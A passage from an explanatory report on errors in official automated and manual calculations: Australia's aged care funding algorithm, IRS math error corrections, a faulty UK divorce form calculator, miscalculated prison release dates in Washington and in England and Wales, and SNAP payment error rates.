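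Anderson also found weak supervision of the organisations that employ the assessors. These organisations hold five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion. The department had not enforced the quality control the contracts required, or checked that all assessors had the mandatory clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. An unqualified assessor may give the algorithm wrong answers, and would also be a poor judge of when to override it.

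The investigation did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, or how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life's statement that many of the outcomes were inappropriate therefore goes further than the evidence. MND Australia, the motor neurone disease organisation, had warned in April that an inquiry focused on complaints could miss the central issue, the algorithm itself (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026). Anderson called for an independent clinical evaluation.

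The most important of the report's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when the tool's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Others were to explain more clearly how to seek a review and to strengthen audits. EconoTimes reports that the department only "noted" the recommendation on substituting decisions and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

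### Why appeals do not give the error rate

Without a clinical evaluation, appeal outcomes are the closest thing to a measure of error. An older person or their registered supporter has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider a decision. In July 2026, Aged Care Guide reported the outcomes of 541 requests.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of all 541 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
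| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers ruled on only 224 of these requests, and changed the decision in 59% of them. That high rate excludes the 215 requests that were withdrawn. If reviewers had ruled on those too, the rate would have been between 30%, if none had succeeded, and 79%, if all had. The published totals do not show why people withdrew. Some may have given up, while others may have received a new assessment or died. The totals also do not show why 102 requests lacked standing, although one possible reason is that a son or daughter applied without being a registered supporter.

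In Aged Care Insite's *Minister defends new aged care tool amid rising concerns*, by contrast, the minister, Rae, rejected claims that the tool was misclassifying people, noting that less than half a per cent of 180,000 assessments had led to a request for review. If 500 people in every 100,000 asked for a review and 24% of them got the decision changed, as in the table, reviewers would change about 120 decisions, or 0.12% of the total. This would be the tool's true error rate only if it had been right about everyone else.

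There are good reasons to doubt that. People often do not know how the tool reached their level, so they have little basis for a challenge. Those with dementia or without family may find it hardest to appeal, and an interview may also be most likely to miss their needs. People who get too much funding have no reason to complain, like Dev with his overpayment. Applying the 59% to all assessments would be just as mistaken, since people are more likely to appeal when something looks wrong.

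A decision changed on appeal does not necessarily mean that the algorithm was at fault. The assessor may have entered a wrong answer, or the family may have produced new medical evidence. An affirmed decision may still rest on a faulty algorithm. If reviewers have to follow the same rules as delegates, they can correct a wrong answer but not an equation that gives too little weight to, say, memory loss. They would have to affirm a funding level that was clinically wrong, so a fault in the equations could affect thousands of people without changing the outcome of any appeal.

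Appeals have risen sharply. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition politician, cites 989 requests in the tool's first five months under the new rules, against 170 in the whole of 2024-25. That is about 14 times as many per month. The rise may mean the tool is making more mistakes than the old system did, but it could also reflect publicity, or assessors no longer being able to fix a bad result before it becomes a decision.

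To estimate the error rate, the department would need to have independent clinicians repeat a random sample of assessments without seeing the tool's result. Two clinicians would have to assess each person, because some of the disagreement with the algorithm would be ordinary disagreement between experts.

### Proposals to bring back a human decision

In June 2026 the government changed how assessors can correct errors in an assessment, a change that HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) considered inadequate. In July it announced an escalation route, through which an assessment organisation will be able to refer a case to the head of the department if it believes that the tool has not catered properly for someone's needs (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*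 (2026)). Ageing Australia, which represents providers, welcomed the plan. The government announced further details in October and expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

Under this route, the person who met the applicant can object to the result but still cannot change it. The department may also struggle with the number of cases. It completed over 130,000 assessments in the March quarter of 2026, so if organisations escalated 1% of them, officials would have about 100 cases to decide each week. Anderson doubted that the July plan would be enough.

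The opposition wants assessors themselves to be able to override the algorithm's result. In June, Senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore that power, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The bill passed the Senate before the winter break, supported by everyone except the governing Labor Party, according to The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*. The government has since blocked it in the House of Representatives, according to a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*.

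In late November 2026 a Senate committee also recommended changing the law to let a person override the algorithms during an assessment. This was one of 19 recommendations in an interim report on Support at Home. Labor senators reserved their comments for the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry by a year, to November 2027.

Before then, the government expects to publish an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities in the first half of 2027. Its findings may also matter for disabled Australians, because the government plans to use computer-generated budgets in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds their support.

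## US tax returns corrected by computer unless the taxpayer objects

In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can change the tax on a person's return, and reduce the refund, before the person can dispute it. This power is called math error authority, although it also covers missing or mismatched identity numbers and some credits that conflict with the agency's records. If the taxpayer objects within 60 days, the IRS must reverse the change, even if the objection comes with no evidence. An older Australian who disputes a funding level, by contrast, has to persuade a reviewer.

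The IRS typically sends several million math error notices a year, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025). The Service, an independent office within the IRS, argues for taxpayers and reports directly to Congress. Most of the published evidence on these corrections comes from the Service and so largely presents the taxpayers' side.

### From a filed return to a smaller refund

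Nora, an invented taxpayer, owes $3,000 in tax before credits and claims a $2,000 credit for her son. Her employer has withheld $3,500 from her wages. She swaps two digits of her son's Social Security number on the form. The IRS system finds that the number does not match its records, removes the credit and recomputes the tax.

| | As Nora filed it | As the IRS recomputed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax before credit | $3,000 | $3,000 |
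| Credit for her son | $2,000 | $0 |
| Tax after credit | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Already withheld | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Refund | $2,500 | $500 |

Nora gets $500 and a notice. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Math Error Part II* reproduces the wording the IRS used in 2021 when a slip like this one cost someone a pandemic credit. The wording listed five possible reasons, including a child over the age limit and a parent with too high an income, and left the taxpayer to work out which applied. The list included a "missing or incomplete" number but not an incorrect one.

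If Nora phones with the correct number, an employee should restore the credit. If she objects within the 60 days but sends no proof, the IRS must still reverse the change. To remove the credit again, it has to use its ordinary procedure, which starts with a formal notice of deficiency and lets her go to the US Tax Court before paying.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service thinks the IRS should still correct the refund after 60 days if she sends a copy of her son's Social Security card, but she can no longer take a refusal to the Tax Court. She could sue for the refund in another federal court, but that would make little sense for $2,000. Someone who owes money after a correction normally has to pay it before suing. People with unpaid bills can still reach the Tax Court later, through a hearing about the collection of the debt.

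### Income matching, where the proposal comes first

The IRS treats unreported income differently. Its computers compare each return with what employers and banks have reported about the same person. If Nora had left out $400 of bank interest, the IRS would have written to propose a higher tax, and she could have agreed or explained the difference. If she had not replied, or they still disagreed, the IRS would have sent a notice of deficiency, which normally gives a taxpayer 90 days to petition the Tax Court. Only then could it have added the tax to her account.

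Under both procedures, a taxpayer who doesn't respond gets a bill. But someone who ignores a letter about bank interest first gets a second, formal notice and another chance to go to court without paying first. Nora gets only one notice, and it sets her only deadline.

The usual justification for the difference is that a bank's report may be wrong, whereas a mistake in addition is visible on the return itself. Nora's mistake doesn't quite fit this justification, because the IRS found it by checking her return against outside records. The mismatch showed that the number was wrong, but it didn't show that she had no son.

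### Who looks at the return first

Some math error corrections involve an IRS employee as well as a computer. By mid-April 2026, the IRS had processed about 139 million individual returns that season, most of them entirely by automation. It had diverted 4.2 million, or about 3%, to error resolution, where an employee must review the return, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That figure is not a count of notices, because it includes mistakes IRS staff made when typing in paper returns.

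How much the review can catch depends on which records the IRS consults. In its replies to recommendations in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Math Error Notices*, the IRS said it looks for the correct information elsewhere on the same return. If Nora had written her son's number correctly on a second form, the IRS could have used it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service also wanted the IRS to check previous years' returns, which would probably show the boy's correct number, but it counted this recommendation as only partially adopted. A reviewer who checks only the current return can correctly confirm the mismatch and still take away a credit that Nora is due.

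The checks compare figures and apply fixed rules. In his letter in the IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026), chief executive Frank Bisignano credits artificial intelligence with helping to find high-risk areas of non-compliance and fraud. He does not say whether AI is used to correct math errors or how staff review its results.

### How often the corrections are wrong

The number of math error notices varies greatly with the tax rules. The IRS had sent 11 million by mid-August 2021, compared with 765,000 in the same period of 2020, according to Newser's *IRS Sending Out Millions of 'Math Error' Notices* (2021). New pandemic credits had confused many people.

 

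The surge lasted into the next year. By 7 April 2022 the IRS had issued 9.4 million notices, of which 8.3 million concerned the pandemic rebate or the child tax credit, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Math Error Notices* (2022).

Nobody has published a current error rate for these corrections. The IRS told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that it can count reductions in tax but cannot tell which ones reversed a math error correction, because the codes that staff enter do not distinguish them. The best evidence is from 2011, when the Taxpayer Advocate Service studied one type of correction, for missing or incorrect dependents' numbers like Nora's, and found that the IRS had later reversed 55% of these corrections.

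The IRS reverses a correction whenever the taxpayer objects in time, with or without evidence, so the 55% reversal rate does not mean that 55% of the corrections were wrong. A firmer figure is the 56% of reversals that the IRS could have identified from its own data. The agency could therefore have avoided about 31% of all these corrections by checking its files before writing to taxpayers.

The study also covered corrections that had stood. In a sample of people who had received no refund, IRS records would have justified reversing the correction completely in 41% of cases and partly in another 11%. The Taxpayer Advocate Service concluded that more than 40,000 people may have missed refunds they were due, averaging $1,274 each and totaling about $51 million. Most had presumably not objected in time, since a timely objection would have required the IRS to reverse the change, so the lack of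 an objection was poor evidence that the correction was right.

These results are 15 years old, and they concern a type of correction that is unusually likely to be wrong. Corrections of simple addition mistakes are probably wrong much less often.

### Why people do not object

Nora is well placed to check the correction because she knows her son's number and has $2,000 at stake. But to object, she has to receive the notice, understand it and realise that she has a deadline.

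In 2021 the IRS left the 60-day limit out of more than five million notices about the pandemic rebate credit. A faulty template caused the omission in every notice, as with the US veterans' department's letters to survivors. The Taxpayer Advocate Service thought the notices were probably still valid, because the law gave people 60 days but did not require the IRS to tell them about the limit. In July 2021 the IRS agreed to add the wording to future notices and to send everyone affected a letter that restarted the 60 days. The Taxpayer Advocate Service understood that these letters would still not explain why the IRS had reduced the credit.

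Some notices never arrive, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Require That Math Error Notices Describe the Reason(s) for the Adjustment* (2024). People who have low incomes or speak little English may have particular trouble responding to the notices they receive.

Even when a taxpayer objects promptly, an IRS employee must read the letter or answer the call. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* reports that the IRS had 3.8 million unprocessed letters and amended returns in April 2025, and that delays in reading replies to math error notices can lead to wrong adjustments and collection action. The agency moved staff from phones to paperwork for the 2026 season, and employees then answered 59% of calls to its main account lines.

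### What the 2025 law requires

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–39* (2025), enacted on 25 November, bans notices that list several possible errors. The IRS must now name the actual error and the line of the return where it occurred, and itemise every resulting change to the tax. It must print the deadline for objecting in bold 14-point type beside the taxpayer's address on the first page. Nora's notice would have to identify the line with her credit and explain that her son's number did not match.

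The law does not require the IRS to explain in the notice what the taxpayer loses by missing the response date, or that she can object without evidence. Some of what the law does require was already IRS practice, since by February 2022 the agency had agreed to put the response date and the start of the explanation on the first page.

The notice requirements apply only to notices sent after 25 November 2026, so the 2027 filing season will be their first large test. The IRS had until May 2026 to let people object in writing, electronically, by phone or in person. A month after that deadline, the Taxpayer Advocate Service was still urging the IRS to develop secure electronic options with immediate confirmation of receipt, which suggests that the online route was incomplete.

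By late May 2027 the IRS must also test sending some notices by certified or registered mail. It must report to Congress how many corrections of each type the test covered, how many the agency reversed and how much money was involved. The agency previously said it could not produce these figures. If it chooses the recipients at random, comparing their replies with everyone else's would show how many people fail to object because ordinary mail did not reach them.

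### The case for correcting first

The IRS received almost 162.8 million individual returns in fiscal year 2025, and its workforce fell from about 102,000 to 74,000 between the start of the 2025 filing season and the start of the 2026 season. If it had to open a formal dispute before making each of three million corrections, and 2% of the taxpayers continued to contest them, there would be 60,000 cases, more than the 52,997 cases of all kinds that its appeals office closed in fiscal year 2025.

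Many errors are also indisputable. The Taxpayer Advocate Service itself gives the example of someone who lists six dependents on one line and multiplies by seven on another. In such cases, a formal notice and a possible court case would delay the correction without making it more accurate.

Correcting a return before paying the refund also means the government does not have to recover the money later. Accounting Today, citing the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reports that the IRS used math error authority to reduce claims by $7.6 billion, or about 2%, in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. The IRS has been unable to link reversals to math errors, so it is unclear how much of that amount it took off wrongly.

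The Treasury wants authority to correct returns on more grounds. Accounting Today reports that the department attributes improper payments of tax credits partly to its lack of this "correctable error" authority. The IRS has estimated that 27% of payments of the earned income tax credit, which goes to low-paid workers, are improper. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) opposes letting the Treasury add grounds by regulation. It argues that Congress should decide for each new ground whether the efficiency is worth the lost protections.

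The argument for correcting first is strong when the return contradicts itself, but much weaker when an agency relies on outside records, as the 2011 study shows for children's identification numbers and Robodebt showed for earnings.

### Mistakes that objections do not reach

Objections rarely reveal overpayments. In 2025 the IRS issued 1.2 million automated payments, worth $2.4 billion, to people who had not claimed the pandemic rebate. The inspector general found that about $448 million went to more than 300,000 people who should not have received it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Wrongly Sent $448 Million in Recovery Rebate Credits* (2026). If all of these wrong payments were among the 1.2 million, they made up at least a quarter of the payments and about 19% of the money. The IRS is asking for the money back and will take it from future refunds.

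Objections are also a slow way to correct the agency's misreading of a rule, because each one changes a single return. In 2026 the Treasury clarified that some unused adoption credits from earlier years could increase a family's refund, which the IRS had ruled out. The agency began recalculating more than 50,000 accounts in late September, and most families do not have to request the change, according to IBTimes UK's *IRS Begins Automatic Refunds for 50,000 US Taxpayers*. The IRS could do something similar for parents like Nora by searching earlier returns for the right number before it removes a credit.

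## Court forms and prison release dates: calculation faults that professionals missed

Nora has to check the IRS's correction on her own, whereas lawyers, judges and trained staff handle the figures in divorces and prison sentences. Yet for years these professionals missed simple faults in two official calculation tools. A court form in England and Wales left debts out of people's net assets, and Washington State released up to 3,200 prisoners too early because its software miscalculated their release dates.

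### Debts missing from a divorce form

When couples in England and Wales divide their property in a divorce, each spouse discloses their finances to the court on Form E. The calculator in the official online version failed to deduct certain liabilities, so it gave the wrong total for net assets, the minister responsible told Parliament (Vara (2016), in *Family Justice*). The fault was in table 2.20 of the form, according to the ministry's answer to Slaughter (2016), in *2016 Parliamentary Question to the Ministry of Justice*.

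Priya and Tom, an invented couple, agree to split everything equally. Priya has assets of £230,000 and debts of £50,000. Tom has £100,000 and no debts.

| | Correct | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's net assets | £180,000 | £230,000 |
| Tom's net assets | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Total | £280,000 | £330,000 |
| Half each | £140,000 | £165,000 |
| Priya pays Tom | £40,000 | £65,000 |

If nobody notices the error, Priya pays £25,000 too much, which is half the missing debt. But there are several chances to notice it. The couple submit Form E early in the case, and Vara pointed out that the two sides often dispute its figures or replace them with later information. The court also looks at other evidence, and a judge who knows about the £50,000 loan can reach the right settlement even if the form's total is wrong.

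The faulty formula was online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014 to mid-December 2015, about two and a half years in all. Vara did not explain why it reappeared.

Family lawyers found the mistake, according to Stowe Family Law's *Government apologises for online divorce errors* (2016). The ministry heard about it on 10 December 2015 and put a corrected form online four days later, but officials did not immediately realise what the fault might mean for past cases. Vara learned of it on 16 December and ordered an investigation. By 21 January, court staff had reviewed all 36,527 cases that contained a Form E from the two periods.

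A wrong figure for net assets appeared in 3,638 files, or 10% of those checked. Of these, 1,403 cases were still open, so staff could warn the courts before any final order. The other 2,235 were closed. Stowe Family Law describes all 3,638 as settlements based on incorrect figures. That count is too high, because the open cases had not finished and some people in the closed ones may have corrected the total before their case ended.

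Nobody has published the number of settlements that came out wrong. One family barrister thought it was likely to be far below 2,235 (*Grovel grovel*, Pink Tape, 2016). Only 51 people had emailed the courts about their cases by 21 January, but this is weak evidence of a low number, because many of those affected had probably not yet heard that their form was wrong.

The fault may have lasted so long partly because few lawyers used the calculator. Kim Beatson, head of family law at a London firm, said in New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015) that practitioners tended not to use the ministry's version and would always verify the figures. If she is right, the people who relied on the official total were disproportionately those without a lawyer to check it.

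The courts wrote to both sides in every closed case, and anyone who thought the error had affected them could ask a judge to change or cancel the order. Family Law's *New forms D650 and D651 to tackle HMCTS errors* (2016) describes the special forms for doing this, which had no fee. Former spouses still had to decide whether to reopen a dispute they had thought was over.

While looking for the cause, officials found the same fault in an old version of Form E1, which people use in some other financial cases, including claims for children. Justice Secretary Michael Gove reported that staff had searched 459 cases and found three wrong forms. The ministry planned to switch off Form E's calculator while it considered the form's future.

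### A Washington sentence, worked by hand

In July 2002 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state corrections department had to count good behaviour in county jail towards a state prison sentence. The department changed its software to comply, but put the steps of the calculation in the wrong order, according to the Washington Governor's Office. As a result, people with sentencing enhancements got too much credit. Peninsula Daily News' *Over 3,000 Washington state prisoners mistakenly freed early* explains that an enhancement is extra time for something like using a gun, and that good behaviour cannot shorten it.

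A simplified, invented example shows why the order matters. A judge gives Marcus 900 days for robbery and a 600-day enhancement for carrying a gun. He has to serve the enhancement first and in full. He can earn one day of credit for every two days he serves of the robbery sentence, so good behaviour reduces it from 900 days to 600.

Marcus spends his first 100 days in county jail and behaves well. Those days count toward the enhancement, so they should earn him no credit. But if the software awards credit for the jail days before it separates out the enhancement, it takes another 50 days off his sentence.

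| | Correct order | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | 600 days | 600 days |
| Robbery sentence | 900 days | 900 days |
| Credit on the robbery sentence | −300 days | −300 days |
| Credit for the jail days | 0 days | −50 days |
| Time to serve | 1,200 days | 1,150 days |

The median prisoner affected left 49 days early. Talking Points Memo's *More Than 3,000 Washington Prisoners Mistakenly Freed Early* reports that the errors ranged from a couple of days to about 600, and that most were 100 days or less. The department first estimated that up to 3,200 prisoners were released early over 13 years, or about 3% of all releases. Another 3,100 people still in prison had wrong release dates.

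A small quality control sample would probably have exposed the fault. With 3% of releases wrong, a random sample of 100 would have included at least one error about 95% of the time. But the reviewers would have had to work out each date from the law, without the software.

The department already had reason to be careful. Northwest News Network's *Hash marks on cell wall don't cut it* (2016) draws on documents showing repeated sentence calculation errors during a 2005 upgrade of the prison computer system. It is unclear whether this fault was one of those errors.

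### Three years from discovery to repair

In December 2012 a victim's family learned that the offender was about to leave prison, did its own calculation and found that he had too much credit. Unlike the prisoner, the family had a reason to complain, and it had only one prison sentence to check.

The department asked its lawyers what to do about everyone else. An assistant attorney general replied by email that officials did not need to recalculate every sentence by hand, because they expected a software update soon, according to The Daily Herald's *Internal review sheds light on role of AG in early release* (2016). The update was delayed repeatedly over three years. The Attorney General's Office later concluded that the advice had been wrong and had contributed to the delay.

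Waiting a few weeks for a repair might have been defensible, but the advice should have been reconsidered as soon as the repair was late. If the early releases were spread evenly over the period, about five people a week left prison too soon, roughly 700 of them after the family had reported the problem. Staff could have recalculated each sentence that included an enhancement as its release date approached, which would have been far less work than redoing every sentence at once.

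At least two deaths have been tied to the early releases, according to the Associated Press article *AG's office admits flawed advice in early prison releases*. The published totals do not make clear how much of the other harm came after 2012.

Governor Jay Inslee first heard of the problem in mid-December 2015. By the time he announced it a few days later, the state had sent five people back to prison, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Computer error freed 3,200 inmates early since 2002*. Inslee hired two former federal prosecutors to investigate. They found nothing criminal, but blamed a series of missteps and several employees who had not prioritized the repair or followed up on it (Associated Press). The Washington Department of Corrections quotes their phrase "systemic failures of process and management" in *Department of Corrections Responds to Investigative Report* (2016).

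The British ministry had an easier job because it could replace a form on a website in four days. But it also started checking old cases within a week of hearing about the fault. Washington made correcting individual sentences depend on repairing the software, so each postponement of the repair left more people with wrong release dates.

### Mistaken releases in England and Wales

Prisons in England and Wales freed 179 people by mistake in the year to March 2026, according to *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026) by HMPPS, the prison and probation service. They freed 262 by mistake the year before, according to Storey's *Almost 200 prisoners released by Ministry of Justice by mistake last year* (2026).

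The monthly number of releases in error averaged 18 from April to November 2025, then fell to between 8 and 10 after the government announced stronger checks. The drop may shrink as more cases emerge. The UK government's *Releases in Error* (2026) explains that some mistakes come to light only when the person returns to custody. The count leaves out cases in which a prison correctly followed a court order that was wrong because of an administrative error.

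The checks followed the release of Hadush Kebatu, a convicted sex offender, in October 2025. The prison let him go when it should have handed him over for deportation, but nobody had miscalculated his sentence. The government asked Lynne Owens, a former head of the National Crime Agency, to investigate his case and then mistaken releases in general.

The *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (Owens, 2026) examined 35 other cases and found a sentence miscalculation in 15 of them. Other common problems were missed information, a wrongly recorded court outcome and mistaken identity, and some cases had more than one problem. Owens did not choose the cases to be representative, so the proportion with a miscalculation (43%) cannot be applied to mistaken releases in general. The prison service has no reliable national breakdown of causes.

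Several people help calculate a release date. A judge sets the length of the sentence, court staff deduct any qualifying time under curfew, and prison staff subtract time already spent in custody and add days for breaches of discipline. In one of Owens's cases, staff overlooked an earlier four-month sentence and gave a man too much credit for time in custody. The prison freed him 148 days early, and he committed a firearms offence before he returned to prison.

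Staff can also make calculation errors. Real World Data Science's *Data Quality Under the Lens* (2026) mentions a man with convictions for serious violence who was released because a clerk had not combined several sentences correctly.

Courts give sentences in days, weeks, months and years, and the order in which staff count these units can change the release date. Suppose someone has to serve one month and ten days from 25 January in a non-leap year. Counting the month first leads to 25 February and then 7 March, while counting the ten days first leads to 4 February and then 4 March. Staff need a rule for which unit to count first, and they have to apply it correctly to each sentence when someone has several to serve in a row.

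Owens counted 20 changes to release policy between March 2023 and November 2025. One, in September 2024, let many prisoners out after 40% of their sentence instead of 50%, but excluded people who had breached a restraining order. The fault was in the rule, as with Ana's outdated exemption. The exclusion did not cover people sentenced under an older, repealed version of that offence, and prisons freed 38 of them.

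### Errors nobody had reported

Owens was alarmed to learn that officials had no regular way of finding mistakes that nobody reported. At her request, the ministry drew a random sample of 386 releases from early 2024 and early 2025, and specialists recalculated the dates by hand.

The specialists found two people whom prisons had released too early without anyone noticing. Both errors were miscalculations. One person left two or three days early (the review gives both figures) and the other left five days early. The specialists also found 14 people whom prisons had held too long, half of them for one day and one for 12 days. Wrongful detention was seven times as common in the sample as undetected early release. The government publishes no separate figures for wrongful detention.

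The ministry concluded that fewer than 1% of all releases were probably too early. Owens disagreed, and the sample is too weak to support the ministry's conclusion. Two of the 386 releases checked were too early, or 0.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 1.9%. The ministry had also removed four mistaken releases from the original sample because it already knew about them. Including them, six of the 390 releases drawn were too early, or 1.5%. That figure may be too high, since the Office for National Statistics put the chance of drawing four known cases at about 0.4%.

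The specialists relied on the courts' paperwork, so they could not detect release-date errors caused by a court recording the wrong sentence.

### A release-date service that depends on typing

In 2024 the prison service introduced a rules-based tool called the Calculate Release Dates Service. Staff type the details from the court's warrant into the prison database, and the tool works out the dates. Officials told Owens that it had removed 45% of manual paper calculations and was 99.996% accurate. They based the accuracy figure on reported bugs, so it does not count bugs that nobody noticed, or dates that were wrong because the data was wrong.

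The random sample gives some idea of how much the data matter. Prison staff had not used the service for 135 of the 386 releases, so the specialists tried it on those afterwards.

| Result when specialists tried the service | Cases |
|---|---|
| Same date as the manual calculation | 38 |
| Wrong date because of a data entry error | 4 |
| No test possible because the record had changed | 93 |

The service gave the wrong date in four of the 42 cases that the specialists could test. It was right in about 90% of them, far below 99.996%, though 42 cases are too few for a precise rate. Staff using the service at the time might also have noticed the bad entry and corrected it.

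For now, staff still calculate dates by hand alongside the service, partly to confirm that someone copied the warrant correctly. This is a more useful check than approving a date on a screen, because the person has to go back to the warrant. But it depends on skill, and in November 2025 only about 70% of these staff had completed the basic course in sentence calculation, and 57% the advanced one. The Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2026) also points to the loss of experienced specialists.

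Officials plan to automate the service end to end. Sending court data straight into the prison system would remove the need to retype them and prevent errors like the four above. But it could also mean that nobody in the prison reads the warrant, and some mistakes start in court. In March 2025 a clerk recorded a 20-week prison sentence as a non-custodial one, and the offender walked out of court. The mistake was discovered months later, after the offender had appeared in court over another assault. An automatic link would have sent the clerk's incorrect entry to the prison system.

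Owens called the service a step in the right direction, but had seen no persuasive evidence that it was reducing errors yet.

### AI for the paperwork

The AI tools that Owens describes do not calculate release dates. The most promising is a "smart inbox" that sends court warrants to the right prison. Without it, staff sort the warrants by hand, and at one prison the courts' inbox received more than 60 emails in two hours. In its first full week of testing at Wandsworth prison in London, the smart inbox found 15 misdirected warrants a day. Another tool looks for aliases and misspelled names.

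A third, a chatbot, would answer staff questions about sentencing policy. Experts in sentence calculation have tested it, and developers are trying to make it more accurate before a wider launch. Owens thought the government should focus on simplifying the calculations before giving staff more advice.

The probation service also uses AI for paperwork. The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) reports on transcription software that speeds up staff work on early releases.

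The government set aside £10 million for AI tools to address the causes of mistaken releases (Ministry of Justice, 2026). In April 2026 it announced a package of up to £82 million, including up to £20 million to digitise the paperwork behind sentence calculations and put smart inboxes in every prison that receives people from court. It is also funding more human checking, with £8 million for manual checks in the courts and 165 extra specialist staff, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors*.

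### What the review recommended

Several of Owens's 33 recommendations would make the calculation easier instead of adding another check. She asked the ministry to explore fixed lengths for months and years, or having judges announce the release date at sentencing. Announcing the date in court would let the lawyers there question it immediately, although the judge would need reliable information about time already served.

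Owens also suggested moving sentence calculation from individual prisons to regional teams of specialists, and linking the court and prison computer systems. She regarded new tools, including AI, as "sticking plasters" unless they were part of that wider plan.

After Kebatu's release, prisons began requiring managers to complete a longer checklist and governors to check releases. Neither group is expert in sentence calculation, so Owens thought their approval probably gave false reassurance. The checklist reportedly stopped mistaken releases of foreign prisoners at two prisons, which is plausible because a manager can see from a file, without recalculating the sentence, that someone is awaiting deportation.

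Owens also recommended regular audits of releases, figures on people held too long as well as those freed too early, and a decision by ministers on how much error they would tolerate. Publishing both figures matters because a prison could reduce mistaken early releases by delaying doubtful ones, which would keep some people in prison past their correct release date.

Ministers accepted the recommendations in April 2026, but the rules have already changed again. Permanent early-release rules replaced the emergency scheme on 1 October, and a further phase on 10 November was due to free about 650 people serving sentences of more than 882 but fewer than 1,163 days, according to LBC's *Record-high prison recalls after criminals freed early to cut jail overcrowding* (2026). For anyone near either limit, a one-day error in the sentence length could affect whether the new rule applies.

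## US food assistance: measured payment errors and AI checks before payment

The main US food aid programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), requires states to draw a random sample of cases every month, whereas Owens had to request a random sample of prison releases. SNAP gives people on low incomes money for groceries, and more than 37 million people received it in March 2026, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). States decide who qualifies and how much they receive, while the federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves.

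Starting in October 2027, most states with high error rates must pay part of the cost of food benefits. Some have turned to AI to check cases before payment. Their results are easy to misread because the official error rates are published long after the payments they cover.

### From one household to an error rate

State reviewers re-examine each sampled household's file, interview the household again and gather new information about its circumstances. They then calculate the benefit it should have received. For example, if a household received $400 for a month in fiscal year 2024 but was due $340, the whole $60 difference counted as a payment error because it exceeded that year's tolerance of $56. If the household was due $350, none of the $50 difference counted.

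The tolerance rose to $57 in 2025 and $58 in 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the programme. It does not apply to households that were ineligible in the month reviewed. Reviewers must still report smaller errors so that the state can correct the benefit.

States together review about 50,000 cases a year, and federal staff recheck about half of them, according to FOX 5 New York's *USDA*. That averages roughly 940 cases per state or territory, few enough for chance to affect the measured error rate. If every household in a state got the same payment, and one in ten had an error worth 60% of it, the true payment error rate would be 6%, but a random sample of 940 cases could easily produce any rate from 4.8% to 7.2%.

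Some states have also biased their own results. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that states had used consultants and review committees to reduce the number of errors they reported. The department published no national error rate for fiscal years 2015 and 2016 because of problems with the data. Selecting cases at random did not prevent this bias, because it arose later, when reviewers decided what to record as an error. The federal second check offers only partial protection because it covers half the cases.

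### What the 10.62% contains

USDA (2026) announced a national payment error rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal year 2025. The rate the year before was 10.93%, made up of 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*. If the 2025 errors were split in the same proportions, states overpaid about $8.6 billion and underpaid about $1.5 billion.

Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins blamed the payment error rate on a lack of accountability in the states. But the rate does not measure fraud, as USDA (2025) acknowledged when it published the previous year's figures. Maxwell School's *Heflin Discusses SNAP Payment Errors in Newsweek Article* (2026) notes that many errors have causes outside the agencies' control, so financial penalties may do little to reduce them.

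Reviewers record a cause for each error they find. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, lists the possible causes and makes an assumption about which ones would be visible from the case file alone.

| Where the error began | Examples | Visible in the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Typed wages incorrectly, ignored rent the household had reported, misapplied a policy | Yes |
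| Applicant | Did not report a job, withheld information | No |
| Computer | Programming error, faulty automatic update of many benefits at once | Yes |

Some errors do not fit neatly into one row. If Luis gives incomplete information that the agency had no duty to verify, the file may or may not contain a clue that something is missing. An employer can also give the agency a wrong figure.

A single management decision can also cause many wrong payments. Alaska misapplied a waiver of the normal rules in 2023, and nearly 60% of its benefit money that year went on the resulting overpayments, according to *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, an unofficial analysis of federal data by leppekja. Handling individual cases more carefully would not have prevented this, because staff were following the state's own policy.

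### What states will have to pay

The 2025 budget law (H.R. 1, or the One Big Beautiful Bill Act) ties the share of benefit costs each state pays to its payment error rate. The table combines the schedule of state shares from the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026) with the number of states at each level in fiscal year 2025, from Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026).

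| Payment error rate | State pays | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Nothing | 9 |
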